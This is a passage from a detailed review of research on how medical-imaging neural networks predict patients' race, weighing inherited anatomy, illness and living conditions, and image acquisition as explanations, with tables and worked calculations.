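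Living conditions seem to have little effect on retinal pigment. Participants in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the least deprived fifth, and the trend was in opposite directions among white and Black participants. Retinal pigment is therefore a clear case of a largely inherited trait that is visible in a medical image and differs between groups.

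### Race from maps of blood vessels

In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing the colour from retinal photographs also removes the information about race. Hospitals photograph the eyes of very premature babies to check for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels that can cause blindness. Developers of diagnostic programs often convert these photographs into grey maps that show only the vessels, partly because they assume this eliminates differences in pigment.

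The team used 4,095 photographs of 245 babies from a seven-centre American study. Parents had described 94 of the babies as Black and 151 as White. All the babies had normal retinal vessels, and the team left out Hispanic and multiracial babies, as well as any with siblings in the data. It put all of each baby's pictures in the same set (training, validation or test), and the test set contained 70 babies.

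A U-Net, a type of network that labels every pixel, had made the vessel maps. Each pixel's brightness represents the U-Net's estimate of the probability that the pixel belongs to a main artery or vein. The researchers then removed more and more information from these maps. They discarded pixels below a chosen probability, turned all remaining pixels the same white, and thinned every vessel to a line one pixel wide, called a skeleton. They trained a new network on each version. To get one result per baby, they took the median of the network's predictions for all of that baby's pictures.

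| What the network received | AUC per picture | AUC per baby |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Vessel map in shades of grey | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Vessel map in pure black and white | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Vessel skeleton | 0.944 | 0.990 |
| Black-and-white map of pixels at least 78% likely to be vessel | 0.775 | 0.891 |
| Skeleton of pixels at least 78% likely to be vessel | 0.795 | 0.943 |
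| Black-and-white map of pixels at most 4% likely to be vessel | 0.970 | 0.997 |

An AUC of 0.995 per baby means the network misordered about six of the 1,161 pairs of one Black and one White baby in the test set. A second member of the team repeated part of the work with a different split of the babies and got an AUC of 0.96 per baby from the grey maps.

The babies were only a few weeks old, so decades of air pollution or heavy work cannot have affected their eyes. The remaining possible explanations are inherited traits, conditions during pregnancy, and any differences in how the centres took the pictures. The team split the data by baby, not by centre, so the test does not show whether the network would have worked at a hospital outside the seven in the study.

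The researchers considered two explanations. Black and White babies' vessels may really differ, as some earlier studies of vessel width suggest. But width cannot explain why the networks succeeded with vessel skeletons, which have no width. The researchers' leading theory was that the U-Net traces vessels differently against a darker background, because 93 per cent of the babies in its training data were White. They admitted that this could not fully explain the findings either, since the U-Net had learned from grey pictures with the contrast evened out.

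The last row of the table further supports their theory. Pixels that the U-Net rated at most 4 per cent likely to be vessel look black to people, and many are not part of the main vessels. Yet when turned white, these pixels predicted race far better than the pixels rated likely to be vessel. Much of the information therefore seems to have come from the low probabilities that the U-Net assigned to the background, where pigment would matter most. Some information remained in the skeletons of the high-probability vessels, perhaps because the U-Net traced more vessels in lighter eyes, as the team's pixel counts suggest, or because the vessels branch differently.

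The journal version, *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence With Risk of Racial Bias* (2023), concluded that information about race can be very hard to remove from fundus photographs. If its theory is right, the signal begins with an inherited trait and reaches the race classifier through a flaw in another program, so it is partly biological and partly an artefact.

### Genetic ancestry in brain scans

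Fundus photographs show pigment because the camera uses visible light. X-ray machines and magnetic resonance scanners do not use visible light, so an inherited signal in their images would probably have to come from anatomy. The most direct way to look for such a signal is to compare scans with DNA rather than with recorded race.

Fan, Bartsch and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the 3D Geometry of the Cortical Surface with Genetic Ancestry*, used DNA to estimate each person's shares of European, West African, East Asian and Native American ancestry, then tried to predict those shares from the shape of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. According to Neuroscience News' *Geometry of Human Brain's Cerebral Cortex Correlates with Genetic Heritage*, the participants were 562 young people aged 12 or over, scanned at ten American sites. Cortical shape accounted for 47 to 66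 per cent of the variation in ancestry, depending on the ancestral group. Folding patterns were the most informative features, and brain size did not explain the result. The researchers found no relationship between brain shape and cognitive ability.

Accounting for 66 per cent of the variation in African ancestry is impressive but leaves sizeable errors. In a sample where African ancestry had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, predictions would typically be off by about 17 points.

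The figure also does not show whether predictions follow the degree of ancestry among people of mixed descent. Suppose half of a sample has no African ancestry and the other half has between 70 and 90 per cent. A program that only recognised which half each person belonged to could account for about 99 per cent of the variation without being able to tell 70 per cent from 90. Researchers would have to test that ability within the mixed group alone. Likewise, accuracy across ten pooled sites does not show whether a model built at nine of them would work at the tenth, where the scanner and the mix of families might differ.

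Living conditions may also affect the brain. Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic and brain similarity independently predict childhood anthropometrics and neighborhood socioeconomic conditions*, studied whether children with similar brains were alike in other ways. Most of the links they found were with body measurements, but some were with neighbourhood wealth or poverty. They found no significant overlap between the effects of brain form and those of genes. They examined the thickness of the cortex, not its folding, so their findings do not contradict Fan and colleagues. But the findings make it unsafe to assume that everything a brain scan reveals about a child's background is inherited.

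Other evidence on ancestry is less direct. Researchers used *ImageNomer* (2023), a tool for exploring brain data, to compare "European Ancestry" and "African Ancestry" groups. From how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together, a model predicted the correct group for 85 per cent of people, against a baseline of 55 per cent. But the researchers also call this variable "race", and a model that sorts people into two groups cannot show whether its predictions follow each person's proportion of African or European ancestry.

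Zou went further in the Stanford HAI interview that Medical Xpress (2023) republished, saying that algorithms often represent patients on a continuous spectrum of ancestry, which might help doctors see differences that a label such as "Asian" hides. This may be true, but a continuous score is not enough to establish it, because a race classifier always produces one. A score of 0.6 for "Black" may come from a blurred image of a patient whose ancestry is entirely West African.

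Inherited differences can help a program sort people yet be too small to matter for other purposes. *Empirical validation of race neutral normative brain morphometry* reports on brain charts, which give the expected size of brain structures by age and sex, much as growth charts do for children's height. The researchers tested charts that do not use race on 4,862 healthy people from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. In one comparison, the charts did about as well as a model made specifically for the population being tested. Faint patterns of brain folding, taken together, could still reveal a good deal about ancestry.

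None of these studies settles whether networks detect ancestry in chest X-rays. The brain evidence concerns a different organ, and Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on recorded race rather than ancestry.

### Bone density

Bone mineral density is the trait people most often suggest as a biological explanation. It is higher on average in Black than in white Americans, and every chest X-ray shows bone. But the two groups overlap so much that density could be at most one cue among several. If their averages were a full standard deviation apart, about one person in six from the less dense group would still have denser bones than the average member of the other group, and density alone would give an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.98 would require a gap of about 2.9 standard deviations, with only about one person in 500 from the less dense group above the other group's average. The actual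 overlap is far greater than that.

Bone density also depends on how people live. A tennis player's racket arm usually has denser bone than the other arm, and diet, smoking, hormones and long illness all affect the skeleton. Genes can strongly influence bone density within each group without accounting for the whole gap between groups. The evidence for an inherited difference is clearer for retinal pigment, because researchers have identified genetic variants that affect it and that differ greatly in frequency between continents.

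An ordinary X-ray also measures bone density poorly. Doctors measure it with a scan that uses X-rays of two energies, which lets a computer subtract the soft tissue. On a chest X-ray, a bone may look bright because it is dense, because the exposure was different or because there is more muscle in front of it. Gichoya and colleagues also found that their networks still predicted race after they capped the brightest pixels. Bone shape is a better candidate than density, and anthropologists have long argued about its connection with race.

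### How anthropologists sort skeletons

In 1992 the anthropologist Norman Sauer asked why forensic anthropologists are so good at identifying race from bones if races do not exist. Forensic anthropologists help the police identify human remains, and knowing the likely race narrows the search through lists of missing people. Sauer answered that race is a social category that can correlate with biological measurements of the skeleton. An expert can therefore predict which category a dead person probably belonged to, but this does not show that the category is a division in nature.

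Clever and Jong (2025), in *Old Bones in New Databases*, describe Fordisc, a computer program built in the 1990s. The user enters up to 21 measurements of a skull and ticks the groups to consider, such as "white males" and "black males". The program compares the skull with its database and reports the closest of those groups, with probabilities. Its developers, Richard Jantz and Stephen Ousley, wrote that the pattern in the measurements was useful whatever its causes: "Biological justifications are not needed." Like Fordisc, a race classifier for X-rays can choose only among the groups it is given. A network trained on Asian, Black and White patients has to divide its probability among those three groups, even for a patient who belongs to none of them.

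In *Region does not mean "race"*, Brace (1995) gave a sharper answer than Sauer. He thought that anthropologists name races because society has taught them which answer people expect. Bones do not directly show skin colour, he argued, but they do allow an accurate estimate of whether someone's ancestors came from Africa, eastern Asia or Europe. Knowing the region is not the same as knowing the race, because "'black' does not entail African". Dark-skinned people also live in southern India and Melanesia, for example. Brace added that the features that identify a region arose by chance and not by natural selection, so they are no measure of anyone's worth. He did not need to claim that they arose by chance, since a trait that natural selection favoured in one climate would not make anyone superior either.

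Brace's reply resembles Goodman's remark that the X-ray networks detect "geographical variation". Brace rejects race as a biological category but accepts that the skeleton carries an inherited trace of where a person's ancestors lived. So although he can be cited against the biological reading of race prediction, he accepts the part of it that concerns the images.

Elizabeth DiGangi and Jonathan Bethard have called for forensic anthropologists to stop estimating ancestry. In Binghamton University's *Down to the bones*, DiGangi explains that researchers have never determined how far the skull and face features that experts judge by eye are inherited. Accuracy figures for ancestry estimates also tend to come from bodies that were later identified, which leaves out the failures. X-ray studies have a similar problem when they exclude patients whose race is missing from the data.

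Kyra Stull and colleagues defended the practice in 2021. They argued that forensic anthropologists accept that race is far too simple a concept to describe human variation, but that skeletal features can still predict a person's probable social race because those features correlate with local populations. Clever and Jong object that methods which tie social categories to body measurements give those categories a biological meaning, whatever the users believe. They traced one set of skulls in Fordisc's database, labelled "Egypt", back to the statistical race science of the early twentieth century. Some anthropologists now estimate "population affinity" instead of ancestry, but other critics think this carries the same risk.

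According to Lizzie Wade's newsletter *Forensic anthropology's race problem*, Allysha Winburn, a forensic anthropologist at the University of West Florida, has questioned whether to continue estimating ancestry at all. Wade also objects that the "Hispanic" category is too broad.

DiGangi's criticism is strongest against features that experts judge by eye, and it shows that nobody has measured how heritable they are. Those features could still be inherited, and the objections to American categories do not affect Brace's claim about regions. Forensic anthropology therefore makes an inherited signal in the skeleton plausible, though nobody has measured it precisely.

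It is harder to judge how much of that signal appears in a chest X-ray. Fordisc relies heavily on the skull, and experts who estimate ancestry by eye mostly look at the skull and face, which chest X-rays largely leave out. The ribs, collarbones and shoulders may carry some of the same information. In the 2022 study, the top third of the image was the most informative, which could reflect the shoulder bones, the soft tissue or how patients stood. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain no DNA data, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a network's scores follow ancestry. The inherited share of the signal in chest X-rays could be large or close to zero.

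Heart scans show that inherited physical traits may contribute little to predictions of race. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, researchers found that networks could predict race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart. The networks did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart, and remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the image. Most of the information about race seemed to come from the fat under the skin and from flaws in the images.

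## Illness, body composition and living conditions as the explanation

The networks in the heart-scan study seem to have used a physical trait, fat under the skin. Genes influence how much of this fat people have and where it sits, but so do diet, work and medicines.

High blood pressure shows how living conditions can change what a scan records. If a man's high blood pressure goes untreated, his heart has to pump harder, and over the years the muscle of its main chamber thickens. An ultrasound shows the thicker wall, and a chest X-ray may show a wider heart. If the pressure also damages his kidneys, fluid can collect in his lungs and appear on an X-ray as a white haze. Another man with the same genes who took cheap tablets from age forty might have none of these signs. The two men might differ only in their insurance or in how far they live from a clinic. If Black patients are less likely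 to get treatment, their scans will differ on average from White patients' scans even if the two groups inherit the same risk.

Chest X-rays contain many signs of ageing and illness. ICT&health's *AI reads biological ageing from routine chest X-rays* (2025) describes a network that estimates how fast a person's body is ageing. In tests on data from 2,097 adults, it was often more accurate than widely used estimates based on chemical marks on DNA. The networks in UCSF's *A Series of CXR-Based Deep Learning Models to Predict Future Healthcare Costs* predicted which patients would be in the top half for healthcare costs, with an AUC of 0.81 one year ahead and 0.73 five years ahead. They presumably detected age and illness, which raise costs. A network could predict race in the same indirect way, by detecting illness or age that correlates with the racial label.

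### Heart ultrasound at two hospitals

A team led by Grant Duffy, of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, tested this idea in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. The team trained networks to predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. It used 433,469 videos of 30,762 Cedars-Sinai patients, filmed from four angles, and 99,909 videos from Stanford, one per patient, all filmed from the angle that shows the heart's four chambers. The table gives AUCs for sex and race, and the average error in years for age.

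| | Trained and tested at Stanford | Trained at Stanford, tested at Cedars-Sinai | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai, same angle | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai, all four angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Age | 7.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.7 years | 7.8 years |
| Black or not | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Asian or not | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| White or not | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

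These AUCs for race are far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues reached with chest X-rays. The ultrasound team concluded that race prediction, unlike age and sex prediction, did not carry over well to the other hospital. The figures do not clearly support this. At Cedars-Sinai, the Stanford network's AUC fell by 0.08 for sex but by only 0.03 for identifying Black patients. With videos from the same angle, it predicted race at Cedars-Sinai better than the network trained there, so the Cedars-Sinai videos must contain more information about race than the local network used.

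The team then divided patients into White and non-White and built training sets of equal size, varying how closely sex was correlated with race. In a balanced set, half of each group were men. At an 80 per cent skew, 80 per cent of the White patients were men and 80 per cent of the non-White patients were women. At a 100 per cent skew, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. The team did the same with age, dividing patients at 65.

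The AUC for race was 0.57 with the sexes balanced and 0.59 with the natural mix of patients. It rose as the mix became more skewed, reaching 0.84 when sex was skewed and 0.85 when age was. Across all the experiments it ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Varying the racial mix had little effect on networks trained to predict sex or age, with AUCs staying between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age.

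The highest results for race follow almost by definition. When every White patient is a man and every non-White patient is a woman, "White" and "male" are the same label, so a network that recognises men also identifies White patients. The test patients must have had the same skew, because a network that detected only sex would have an AUC of 0.5 for race on a balanced test set. The lowest results are more informative, because they show that the network had little left to use once age or sex no longer predicted race.

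Age and sex differ much less between racial groups in real hospitals. In the study's preprint, *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022), the average age at Cedars-Sinai was 67.7 for scans of White patients and 63.0 for scans of Black patients, and men accounted for 58.5 and 54.1 per cent of the scans. A program that knew only each patient's exact age and sex would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.58 at Cedars-Sinai and 0.60 at Stanford. Age and sex could therefore account for most of the AUC of 0.60 that the Cedars-Sinai network reached from one angle, but not for the 0.72 from four angles or the 0.74 at Stanford.

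Illness could explain some of the rest. At Cedars-Sinai, 71 per cent of the scans of Black patients came from people with high blood pressure, compared with 60 per cent for White patients. For chronic kidney disease, the figures were 41 and 25 per cent. Coronary artery disease was less common in the scans of Black patients, at 28 per cent compared with 36 per cent. A simple statistical model that received only patients' recorded illnesses separated White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62. According to the preprint's methods section, the model also used age and sex, in which case illness alone would predict race less well. But the videos show heart disease in more detail than the records do.

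*Non-Causal Inference*, a blog post by researchers who ran such experiments, compares race prediction with detecting cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A network trained to detect ascites, the fluid that often collects in the abdomen of people with cirrhosis, identified the patients with cirrhosis at least as well as a network trained on cirrhosis itself. So the cirrhosis network was probably detecting the fluid. The post suggests that race networks similarly detect that Black patients in hospital databases tend to be "sicker and older". According to the preprint, however, Black patients were about five years younger than White patients at both hospitals. An age difference in either direction still helps a network predict race.

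Indirect prediction is a good explanation for heart ultrasound, but the experiments don't exclude a weak direct signal. They show that a network will use age or sex when a researcher makes them correlate with race, and many other differences between the groups remained. The researchers say they cannot generalise their findings to other kinds of scan. Their videos, shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, show a wedge of tissue around the heart, while a chest X-ray also shows the shoulders, the ribs, and the fat and muscle over them.

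### Age and sex in chest X-rays

Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, ran a similar experiment on chest X-rays. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to classify patients as White or non-White, then changed the mix of patients in the test set without retraining the networks. This is a better test of what a network relies on, because Duffy's team had built the shortcut into the training images, which made the network likely to learn it.

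Each test set had equal numbers of White and non-White patients. At a skew of *x* per cent, *x* per cent of the White patients were women and *x* per cent of the non-White patients were men. A second series did the same with age, divided at 40. The network trained at Stanford had an AUC for race of about 0.93 on Boston X-rays at a skew of zero. At 100 per cent, this fell to about 0.87 for sex and 0.85 for age. Its AUC for predicting sex stayed at about 0.99 whatever the racial mix. (The abstract also reports a drop of 0.07 or 0.08 for every 10 per cent of skew. That would take the AUC well below 0.5, so those figures must be for the whole range.)

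Taken literally, the definition makes every White patient a man at zero skew and a woman at 100 per cent. Between those extremes, the AUC of a network that detected only sex would go from near 1 to near 0, or the reverse. This network's AUC fell by 0.06, from 0.93 to 0.87. By the bell-curve formula from the discussion of the 2022 study, those AUCs put the two groups 2.09 and 1.59 standard deviations apart. If the network's use of sex widens the gap at one extreme and narrows it equally at the other, sex contributes about 0.25 standard deviations and everything else about 1.84. The same calculation for age gives 0.31 for age and 1.78 for everything else.

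Bachina and colleagues conclude that race prediction "may primarily be mediated by the detection of other confounding features". In their own results, the two confounders they tested appear to have only a small effect, but others they did not vary, such as illness and build, could still have a large one.

### Where the signal lies in heart scans

*An investigation into the causes of race bias*, the heart-scan study from King's College London, used magnetic resonance images of 436 UK Biobank volunteers, half of them Black and half White. The researchers paired each Black volunteer with a White volunteer of the same sex and within a year of the same age, so neither age nor sex could reveal race. Every image came from a single scanner in Cheadle, in the north of England. The researchers trained networks to predict race on 352 volunteers and tested them on the other 84, where guessing would be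 right half the time.

| What the network received | Share of races predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.9% |
| Whole image with the heart blurred | 91.3% |
| Only the outlines of the heart that experts had drawn | 74.2% |
| Image cropped tightly around the heart | 55.4% |

The researchers also made heat maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction. The most influential area was in the heart in 6 per cent of images and elsewhere in the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 per cent. In another 50 per cent it was an artefact, a flaw in the image that does not correspond to anything at that spot in the body. Artefacts can still carry information about the body. In "ghosting", for example, faint copies of the layers of skin and fat appear across the picture, so a network that uses these copies may be using information about the fat.

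A network evidently does not need the heart to predict race. The heart still appears to contain some information about race, because the outlines alone gave 74 per cent. Part of that may come from where the heart sits in the frame, which cropping removes. The cropped-image network may also have missed weak cues because it was trained on only 352 people.

Fat is a plausible source of the signal, though the evidence is indirect. Black volunteers had an average body-mass index of 28.6, against 26.9 for White volunteers. Because the gap is so small, someone who knew only the index would guess race correctly about 57 per cent of the time. Lee, the study's first author, cites research in which Black people with a given index tended to have less fat around the organs and more under the skin, but adds that the study did not directly investigate fat.

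The researchers repeated the test with volunteers matched on body-mass index as well as age, and accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent. If that figure is right, body build accounted for nearly everything the network had learned. But it is hard to reconcile with the small difference in body-mass index between the groups, and it is identical to the figure for cropped images. Matching may also have left fewer people to train on. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

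The team mainly wanted to explain why programs that outline the heart are less accurate for some racial groups. It found that these programs' internal features predicted race correctly about 95 per cent of the time, even when the programs had been trained on people of only one race. Training on cropped images narrowed the gap in accuracy but did not close it.

The experiments show only that the signal is mostly outside the heart, which does not establish Lee's view that such networks learn social patterns. The researchers did not examine whether neighbourhood deprivation explained any of the difference.

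### Predicting insurance from an X-ray

An X-ray doesn't show a patient's health insurance, so a network that predicts insurance from the image must do so indirectly. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR to identify patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It had an AUC of 0.70, the same as age alone. Another network predicted whether patients were married with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.58 from age alone.

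Such predictions can also work at other hospitals. Adleberg and colleagues tested networks on images from an urban hospital system outside the training data, and the AUC was 0.675 for insurance status and 0.832 for self-reported ethnicity (AuntMinnie, *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays*). The networks may also have relied on age to predict insurance status, since nearly all Americans over 65 qualify for Medicare, a public insurance program.

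Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, tried to remove the effects of age and disease by keeping only patients under 65 whose X-rays were labeled "no finding" and showed no medical devices. This left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. They trained three kinds of network to distinguish private from public insurance. The best had an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, and the worst had 0.62 and 0.61. When they assigned the insurance labels at random, all three networks did no better than chance.

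Five statistical models given patients' age, sex and race, but no image, had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.59. The best network did almost as well (0.695) when the researchers trained it only on White patients in Boston, so it was not simply detecting race. As in the 2022 race study, blacking out any one of nine squares made little difference, and a single square from the top of the image was more useful than one from the bottom.

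Chen and colleagues think the signal probably comes from patients' bodies, "shaped over time by social environment, nutrition, stress, and comorbidity" (other illnesses). One of their reasons is that the result was strongest in Boston, where all the images came from one hospital. That is weak evidence, because a single hospital has many machines and departments, and the researchers accept that positioning and exposure could contribute. Their "public" group also includes people under 65 on Medicare, who generally qualify because of a long-term disability or kidney failure, so the network may have detected serious illness that does not count as a finding on a chest X-ray.

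Even so, if an X-ray with no finding can reveal something about a patient's insurance, it still carries marks of illness, hardship or the care the patient received. That weakens an apparent argument against illness and living conditions as the explanation, which is that Gichoya and colleagues found race prediction worked about as well on patients with no finding as on everyone else.

However, insurance explains very little of the race signal. In the Boston training data from Chen's study, 43.5 per cent of images of White patients came from people with private insurance, compared with 27.1 per cent of images of Black patients. A classifier using only insurance type would separate the two groups with an AUC of just 0.58, or 0.67 at Stanford, where the gap was wider. Insurance is a crude measure of how people live, and better measures would separate the groups more clearly. But reaching 0.98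 would take much stronger signs of living conditions than the insurance study detected, or many independent ones, as in the twenty-cue example.

### Race from nurses' notes

Race can also be predicted from medical records without images. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, used nurses' notes on 28,032 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 29,807 at Columbia University's hospital in New York. They deleted words that state a patient's race, such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", and at Columbia also neighbourhoods and other place names that would reveal it. Their best model still distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two physicians who read some of the Boston notes identified the patient's race correctly 54 per cent of the time and usually said they were guessing.

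Because the data are words, the researchers could see which ones the model used. By far the strongest clue to a Black patient in Boston was "mongolian", the old name for a bluish birthmark that is common in babies with darker skin. "Sickle", "asthma" and abbreviations for high blood pressure also pointed to Black patients, as did "baptist" in New York. "Reddened", "pale", "bruising" and "husband" pointed to White patients. Marriage rates do not fully explain "husband", which appeared in the notes of 64 per cent of married White women and 50 per cent of married Black women. After the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73.

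The birthmark and sickle-cell disease are both inherited, so this result does not prove that race prediction is social, even though notes contain no anatomy. The words about skin depend on inherited pigment and on whether nurses notice bruises on dark skin, which the researchers suspect they often miss. The notes combine inheritance, illness, family life and nurses' habits, and a model trained to predict race uses any of these that improve its predictions. The same may well be true of chest X-rays, but nobody can list the features that a network uses there.

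### Matching patients on illness or build

Comparing only patients with the same illness or build may remove inherited differences along with social ones. Suppose that Black patients in a study have an average body-mass index of 28 and White patients 26, and that a network relies entirely on build. If researchers compare only patients with the same build, its AUC for predicting race will fall to 0.5, whether the gap in build came from genes, diet or both.

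Variants of the *APOL1* gene raise the risk of kidney disease, and they are common in people with West African ancestry but very rare in Europeans. Matching patients on kidney disease would remove some of the effect of these variants along with the effect of untreated high blood pressure.

The objection is sound. Contrary to a common inference, a signal that disappears when researchers control for illness or build is not necessarily social. Matching can show which trait carries the signal, but not where the trait came from.

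The objection does not affect the experiments on age and sex. A patient's age at the time of a heart scan is not inherited, and Black and White families have sons and daughters in nearly equal proportions. If Black patients at Cedars-Sinai are younger than White patients and more often women, that reflects who falls ill and who gets a scan, so balancing the groups on age and sex does not remove inherited differences in anatomy.

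The opposite mistake is to treat any difference that remains after matching as inherited. Doctors compare a patient's lung capacity with the value expected for someone of the same height, age and sex. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that height explained nearly all of the difference in lung capacity for Hispanic people but only a small part of it for Black people. Sitting height, which depends on the length of the trunk, explained some of the rest. A researcher who matched people on standing height alone might have mistaken a difference in body proportions for a difference in the lungs.

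Matching patients on recorded illness leaves similar differences unaccounted for, because people who rarely see a doctor have few diagnoses on file, even if their X-rays show disease. In *Detecting Racial/Ethnic Health Disparities Using Deep Learning From Frontal Chest Radiography*, Pyrros, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this gap between actual and recorded illness by race and social position. They compared the vascular disease that a network found on chest X-rays with the disease in administrative records. Unrecorded illness also matters for the 2022 race study, because its tests of disease relied on labels from radiologists' reports, which mention only what a radiologist noticed and thought worth writing down.

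UK Biobank could help separate inherited from acquired differences, because it has DNA and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation for the people it scanned. The King's College researchers used only volunteers whose hearts an expert had outlined by hand. That left 4,928 of the 78,166 with heart scans, of whom only 238 were Black. Predicting race from a whole image does not require outlines, so a larger study could check whether a network's scores vary with ancestry among people in equally deprived neighbourhoods, and with deprivation among people of similar ancestry.

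## Image acquisition and processing as the explanation

Illness can change an X-ray without visibly changing the chest, because staff often image very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and the resulting image differs from one taken with the patient standing. If Black and White patients tend to arrive at different stages of illness, or on different wards, a network could distinguish their images by how staff took them and how software processed them.

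### How an X-ray becomes a file

For the standard view, the patient stands with the chest against a flat detector, and the beam enters through the back. A patient who cannot stand sits or lies with the detector behind the back, and the beam enters from the front. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in the second case it is further from the detector and casts a bigger shadow. If *D* is the distance from the X-ray tube to the detector, and *d* the distance from the heart to the detector, the shadow is wider than the heart by a factor of

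*D* / (*D* − *d*)

Suppose a standing patient's heart is 12 cm wide and 8 cm from the detector, and the X-ray tube is 180 cm from the detector. The heart's shadow is 12.6 cm wide. At the bedside, with the tube 100 cm from the detector and the heart 16 cm from it, the same heart casts a shadow 14.3 cm wide.

Staff choose the bedside view mainly because a patient is too ill to stand. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, Yayan (2026) points out that the direction of the beam may therefore reflect how ill the patient is as well as technique. A network that predicts race from beam direction may be using both.

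The exposure depends on the voltage, which determines how easily the X-rays penetrate the body, and on the current and duration, which determine how many there are. The fraction of X-rays that passes through a thickness *x* of tissue is e^(−μ*x*), where μ is about 0.2 per centimetre for soft tissue. Four extra centimetres of fat or muscle therefore reduce the X-rays reaching the detector to e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent, of what they would otherwise be. Many fixed machines compensate by measuring the radiation as it arrives and stopping when there is enough. The screening programme in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* used such automatic control and set the same voltage and current for everyone. At a bedside, staff often have to estimate the exposure from the patient's size.

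Software then turns the detector's readings into a picture. A raw reading typically lies between 0 and 4,095, and a brightness window sets which readings become black, which become white, and how the greys are spread between them. With a window from 1,000 to 3,000, a reading of 2,000 becomes a middle grey, about 128 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a window from 500 to 2,500, the same reading becomes 191, a much lighter grey. Manufacturers also sharpen edges and adjust contrast in their own ways. Researchers then usually reduce the picture to 256 grey levels and shrink it to a few hundred pixels a side, and they may also compress it in a way that discards fine detail.

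Any of these steps can differ by race if patients of different races go to different wards or hospitals. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a collection of medical notes from Johns Hopkins in which about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. If X-rays from the same wards had a similar mix, a network could predict race well there by recognising the machine used in the children's clinic, or simply by recognising children. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, describes a similar problem in networks meant to detect pneumonia or COVID-19, which had learned which hospital an X-ray came from.

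Beam direction, or view position, is the imaging difference whose figures by race are easiest to check. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* summarises earlier work as finding that technical settings such as view position are "major contributors" to race detection. That is hard to reconcile with the generative-AI study's figures, which imply that view alone would separate Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.535. View may matter more in combination with other cues, since it also changes where the shoulder blades lie and how much of the arms is visible.

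Differences in imaging direction cannot be the whole explanation. Networks trained on 55,174 images from Boston predicted ethnicity at an outside hospital system with an AUC of 0.832. According to AuntMinnie, all the training images were taken back-to-front, so the networks had no differences in direction to learn from.

### Predicting race from grey levels alone

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded all spatial information from 298,827 frontal chest X-rays, which came from MIMIC-CXR and academic centres in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis. For each image, they calculated the percentage of pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255. They excluded level 0, which often comes only from processing, such as rotating the image. Shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change these 255 percentages.

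The lists differed between racial groups by more than chance would produce. As a check, the researchers repeatedly split patients of the same race at random into two halves and found no significant difference between the halves.

They then trained a neural network and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict race from the lists. The neural network's best AUC was 0.69, for separating Black from White patients. The headline AUC of 0.77 was for a different task, separating Black patients from everyone else, and came from boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

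The AUC of 0.77 for the boosted trees is probably a mistake. The results table gives them an accuracy of 68.5 per cent and an AUC of 0.772 on this task, and gives the neural network an accuracy of 77.0 per cent and an AUC of 0.684 on the same images. Black patients account for 25.4 per cent of the images, so a program that labelled every image "not Black" would be right 74.6 per cent of the time, more often than the table reports for the trees. If someone entered the trees' two figures in the wrong columns, their real AUC is 0.685, almost the same as the neural network's.

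The best results also come from pooling data from all the hospitals, which gives a program an extra clue. The table shows AUCs for separating Black from White patients.

| Images | Neural network | Best tree-based program |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| The other three centres | 0.625 | 0.668 |
| All four together | 0.692 | 0.704 |

Both programs did better on the pooled images than on either part. About 45 per cent of the Black patients' images come from Boston, compared with 73 per cent of the White patients' images. A program given only whether an image came from Boston would therefore predict race with an AUC of 0.64. The grey levels may well indicate whether an image came from Boston, because the Boston files were already processed, while Burns and colleagues converted the other hospitals' files themselves. The improvement from pooling therefore looks like the result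 of the programs detecting which hospital an image came from.

Grey levels still predict race within a single centre, where the best result was 0.741, from a tree-based program in Minneapolis. So something in the brightness of the images differs by race even within one hospital.

### Machine, body or both

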